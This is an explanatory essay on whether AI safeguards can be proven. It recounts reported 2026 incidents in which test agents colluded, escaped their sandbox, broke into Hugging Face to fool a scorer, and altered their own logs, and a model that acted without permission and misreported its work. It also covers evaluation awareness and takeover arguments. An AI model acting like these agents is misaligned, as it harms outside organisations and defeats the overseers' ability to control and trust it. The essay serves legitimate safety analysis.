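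Learning from a failure also takes time. Regulators grounded the Comet in April 1954, and a redesigned version began carrying passengers in October 1958. Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every six months. During a delay as long as the Comet's, that length would double nine times, or increase about 500-fold. By the time developers learned the lesson, they would be working with a very different system.

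Barak considers AI safety harder than aviation safety partly for this reason. He says AI might go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade, and that it has no single measure of success like a safe landing. He still expects lessons from current models to carry over, because he thinks future systems will largely be scaled-up versions of them. But people can be slow to apply lessons they have learned. In 1996, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data hasn't changed. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, yet many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

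Faster AI research might shorten these delays, since AI systems can also run tests and look for flaws. They would help most with problems a computer can check quickly, and much less with tests that require waiting months to see how a system behaves, or with getting institutions to act on the results. Developers could also slow down, as LeCun's analogy seems to recommend. The British airline that owned both lost Comets stopped flying the type after the first broke up in January 1954. It resumed flights in March without knowing the cause, and the second broke up about two weeks later.

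### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** Engineers design a jet engine part by part and can usually explain what each part does. AI developers design the training process, and understand much less about what comes out of it.
2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** An engine doesn't want anything, and a crack in a cabin doesn't wait for the test to end. A misaligned AI might.
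3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** Engineers can run an engine on a test stand and see whether it breaks. Nobody can run a full test of whether an AI would take over, because a failed test would be a takeover.
4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** Aviation survived its worst crashes, though the passengers did not, and NASA could pay for another probe. There would be no one to ground the fleet after a permanent loss of control.
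5. **How large is the gap?** Engines and probes don't outthink anyone, so their record says nothing about a safeguard's chances against a more capable opponent. Gradualists hope to keep the gap small at every step, which becomes harder the faster the systems improve.

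## What tests of AI systems have caught and missed

Gradualists expect developers to find an AI system's dangerous habits in tests, while they can still correct them. In 2026 OpenAI did this at least twice, and held back a model each time. But one of the most serious failures of the year also happened during a test, and OpenAI didn't discover it until a week after it ended.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

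In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, a research prototype and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, could attack software. The test, called ExploitGym, gives a program with a known weakness to an agent, which is a copy of a model that works by itself with tools such as a command line. The agent has to use the weakness to retrieve a secret string of characters, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a closed environment to keep the agents off the internet.

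The trouble had begun two months earlier, as the timeline in OpenAI's technical report shows.

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 8–13 | During training, one tried to get internet access to finish a spreadsheet task. Others began leaving notes for each other on a shared server. | |
| By May 26 | Reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed the notes and the internet access |
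| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | Responders investigated an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the server down and fixed the flaw. Tests resumed on July 7. |
| July 8–10 | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and found login credentials for Hugging Face | |
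| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| July 16–17 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. |
| July 19–21 | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to connect the two events on July 20, and it told the public the next day |

Hugging Face detected the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent and went to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI eventually discovered that the agent was its own because of an alert from a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the attack from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

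Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The failure to act seems more important. Responders knew on June 27 that agents were using the server as a message board, and on July 5 they found that someone had taken control of it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the message board. Staff could have stopped the test in June but, like Wiener's factory owner, saw no need to. They paused tests in July but resumed them on July 7, after fixing the flaw they had found.

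Other developers then reported similar break-ins during tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations and Meta's into one, and that Google disclosed three more after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

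### What the investigators found

OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were copies of the research prototype, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

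The agents were trying to score well on the test. They had found a way to work out the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks without the attack.

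METR's evidence shows that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the information would be useful to the group and because they were inclined to help their "peers". This contradicts early accounts, which suggested that the agents hadn't understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote that they may not even have considered the work cheating, and Goertzel said much the same.

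Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of them small trials. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different records, but overseers who rely on logs would want to know which report is right.

The investigation had limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read them all, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, did most of the analysis. METR says these copies often showed poor judgement, and that it can't rule out that they lied. OpenAI chose the period, and the two organisations agreed on the seven questions, most of which resembled ones METR had proposed earlier. OpenAI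 could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. The investigation didn't cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

In its own account of how the behaviour arose, OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and that some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they could keep working.

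Training had encouraged the cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software it wasn't allowed to see. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. After the attack, OpenAI went back over old records and found that cheating and attempts to probe systems the agents weren't meant to touch had both increased during the training that produced the prototype. The evidence had been available during development, but no test had checked for it.

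OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, and the monitoring may still miss a different kind of attack.

The monitoring got a better test on September 20, when an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This response was far better than in June, when staff let the test continue, but still slower than OpenAI's August plan seems to require. Under that plan, staff who receive a severe alert are supposed to pause the work unless they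 can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI then halted training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had added further precautions.

### Models that OpenAI held back

Tests of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, had already led the company to change its plans. In August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back a large training run until August 28. When OpenAI announced the release, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

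These tests measured what Astra could do. Two other sets of tests examined whether it would stay within its instructions, and they gave different impressions. OpenAI said that Astra kept within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers. The Next Web reported that Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

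Both results may be correct, since a model can behave better than its predecessor in ordinary coding and worse in a simulated attack. But anyone who saw only one result would have expected the wrong behavior in the other setting.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the same outside institute had also recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

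OpenAI's clearest success was with GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on without asking for permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI had planned to release it in October but shelved the release in September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting.

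Mint reports that the model had also improved by becoming less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. The prototype that attacked Hugging Face was unusually persistent too. Customers will pay for an agent that keeps trying, so developers have a commercial reason to strengthen persistence, even though it makes an agent more likely to overstep its limits. In this case, however, OpenAI dropped a planned release.

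The decision shows that a developer can find misbehaviour before release and act on it. But these faults showed up in tests, and a model that misbehaved only when nobody was checking might have passed them.

Anthropic's latest delay had a different cause. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and that no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors, Scripps News reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In August the company had insisted that its safety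 measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The delay is therefore a precaution, not an example of a test catching a problem. However, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said this was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry.

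### When the model knows it is a test

An AI that recognizes it is being tested may behave well only during the test, just as a student may drive carefully during a driving test and speed on the way home. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, had already complicated the shutdown experiments.

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published an experiment on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. They trained models to avoid such actions, and the rate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that someone might be testing their alignment. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

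Anthropic reported a similar problem that month in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit, the model said that it might be in a test. This figure doesn't include cases in which a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

Passing a test can be much weaker evidence of safety if an unsafe system can recognise the test. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a system is unsafe. Safe systems always pass their test. An unsafe system fails 90% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test, and always passes if it does.

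| Chance that an unsafe system recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance that a system that has passed is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 55% | 12% |
| 90% | 91% | 19% |
| 100% | 100% | 20% |

If the system is certain to recognise the test, the developers learn nothing from a pass and are left with the 20% they started with. Repeating the test doesn't help if the system recognises it each time for the same reason. A failure is still informative, because safe systems don't fail in this example. OpenAI based its decision about GPT-6.1 Astra on failures, and evaluation awareness gives little reason to doubt them.

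The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were in a test, but this didn't make them behave well. They had read the research paper describing the test and discussed the scorer at length. They did what they thought would get them a passing score and hid what they thought the scorer would penalise. Evaluation awareness can therefore lead to better or worse behaviour, depending on what the model believes the test rewards.

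OpenAI found many attempts by models to fool automated graders, but little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. METR noticed that the agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, even though a scorer that could read it would have seen everything. So reading a model's reasoning is one of the best checks developers have at present. It would stop working if models learned to keep incriminating thoughts out of the text, and training that punished such thoughts might teach them to do that.

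### What a safety case has to show

Engineers in other industries write a safety case, an argument that their system is safe, instead of relying on a list of passed tests. This lets someone else look for gaps in the argument.

Google DeepMind published a safety case of this kind, arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming. The company reasoned that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own position) and the ability to act covertly as well as the best humans. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

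This approach avoids the difficult question of what the model's goals are. It is a kind of containment argument that relies on the model's own weakness.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining DeepMind's safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the company for publishing a clear argument but find serious gaps. The safety case didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to supply a definition, such as losses above a billion dollars or at least 100 deaths from one incident. It also covered "internal deployment" without specifying whether that meant a small research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

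The reviewers objected mainly to the first part, in which Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need equal skill. They found no worked examples or data behind this and called it an intuitive analogy. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a programming error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over 460 million dollars.

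Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' threshold of a billion dollars, but the losses from CrowdStrike's outage were well above it. Both accidents show that a single change can cause enormous damage without any stealth if it reaches an important system and ordinary checks miss it. They don't show that a saboteur would get away with making such a change deliberately.

The July attack supports the reviewers on this point, because the agents got into Hugging Face without much stealth. They left tens of thousands of messages on a company server and set off alerts. The damage was well short of the reviewers' definition of severe.

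The reviewers also point out that such a safety case will not stay valid for long. It depends on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to add because they make the product more useful. A system far more capable than its overseers would have these abilities, so its developers would need to argue either that its safeguards hold despite them or that it would not try to use them. No public example has yet shown how to make either argument convincingly for such a system.

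According to Mathur, Amodei wants governments to require risk assessments before companies train new frontier models or use them internally. The events of 2026 support that timing, because requiring a safety case only before release would not have protected Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

### An escalating conflict or poor security?

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave three public lectures on the risk that AI systems will take over. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. Christiano says developers are in an escalating conflict with the systems they build, and calls their fixes "promising but partial". Training rewards high scores, and he argues that this produces models that increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat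 more cleverly.

He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim to take full control. He puts the chance of a takeover at about 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can, but concedes that no model or record of similar cases supports any particular number.

OpenAI's data give some support to the idea of escalation. In one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to share, increased sharply. The series of disclosures from July to September is weaker evidence, because part of the apparent increase comes from companies starting to look for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by going back over 141,000 test runs.

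There is even less evidence about Christiano's two missing steps. METR's inquiry didn't cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An agent that attacks a company to get a better score might also attack its overseers if they stood in the way of that score, but nobody has shown that these agents would have.

An essay in the Breakthrough Journal explains the same events differently. Its two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that training had rewarded cheating, and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured environment with the safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to its limits to find out how it fails. LeCun also blames badly designed test environments.

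OpenAI's follow-up experiments partly support them. When OpenAI gave its models the instructions and software that customers use, the models' tendency to break into systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. An additional AI reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tried it on.

But the essay goes too far in saying that every prominent incident involved contexts designed to test a model's limits. The first attempt to get around the restrictions in May came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet, and the September incident also happened in training. The comparison with test flights also has a weakness, because test pilots fly where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone else, while Hugging Face hadn't agreed to take part.

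Both accounts hold that training rewarded cheating and that the agents then applied what they had learned to a new setting. They disagree about whether better security and training will keep up as the systems improve. Good security would probably have stopped this attack, but the same security might not stop a more capable attacker.

These safeguards failed against systems that were not more capable than people overall. METR found that models closely related to the agents were unreliable analysts with worse judgement than human researchers. But the agents already had a narrow advantage over people in some abilities that matter for control. They found previously unknown software flaws, worked for days without rest and shared discoveries with hundreds of copies.

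Christiano's side can argue that if one of the richest AI companies lost control of such systems, it is likely to do worse with more capable ones. The other side can reply that the failure is weak evidence about how well good safeguards work, because OpenAI hadn't used the safeguards it had. People understood within weeks what had gone wrong and could repair it.

The second argument is fair, but overseers will always be people who sometimes ignore an alert or restart a test too soon, so a safeguard that works only when nobody makes such mistakes isn't a good one. The record supports the claim that testing can reveal some dangerous behaviour early enough to change a developer's plans, but not the stronger claim that developers can prove safeguards during development. OpenAI believed in July that its environment was closed, and had resumed testing after repairing it.

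### The five questions

1. **Who designed whom?** OpenAI designed the agents, the test and the environment, and its own training had rewarded some of the cheating. Being the designer helped most afterwards, when investigators could read the agents' reasoning.
2. **Does the stronger party want to escape the limit?** The agents wanted a passing score, and getting out seemed to help. Given solvable tasks, most of them might never have tried.
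3. **Can the weaker party check results more cheaply than it could produce them?** A monitor flagged the September incident in 15 minutes. METR's analysis of the July attack used about $400,000 worth of computing, and the researchers still had to trust an AI to do most of the reading.
4. **Can the weaker party survive a failure and correct it?** It did this time. Hugging Face shut the agents out, and OpenAI rebuilt the affected systems and locked the prototype away.
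5. **How large is the gap?** It was small overall and already large in speed and numbers. A clean test becomes less reassuring as the gap grows, because a more capable system is better at recognising a test and at working out what the testers want to see.
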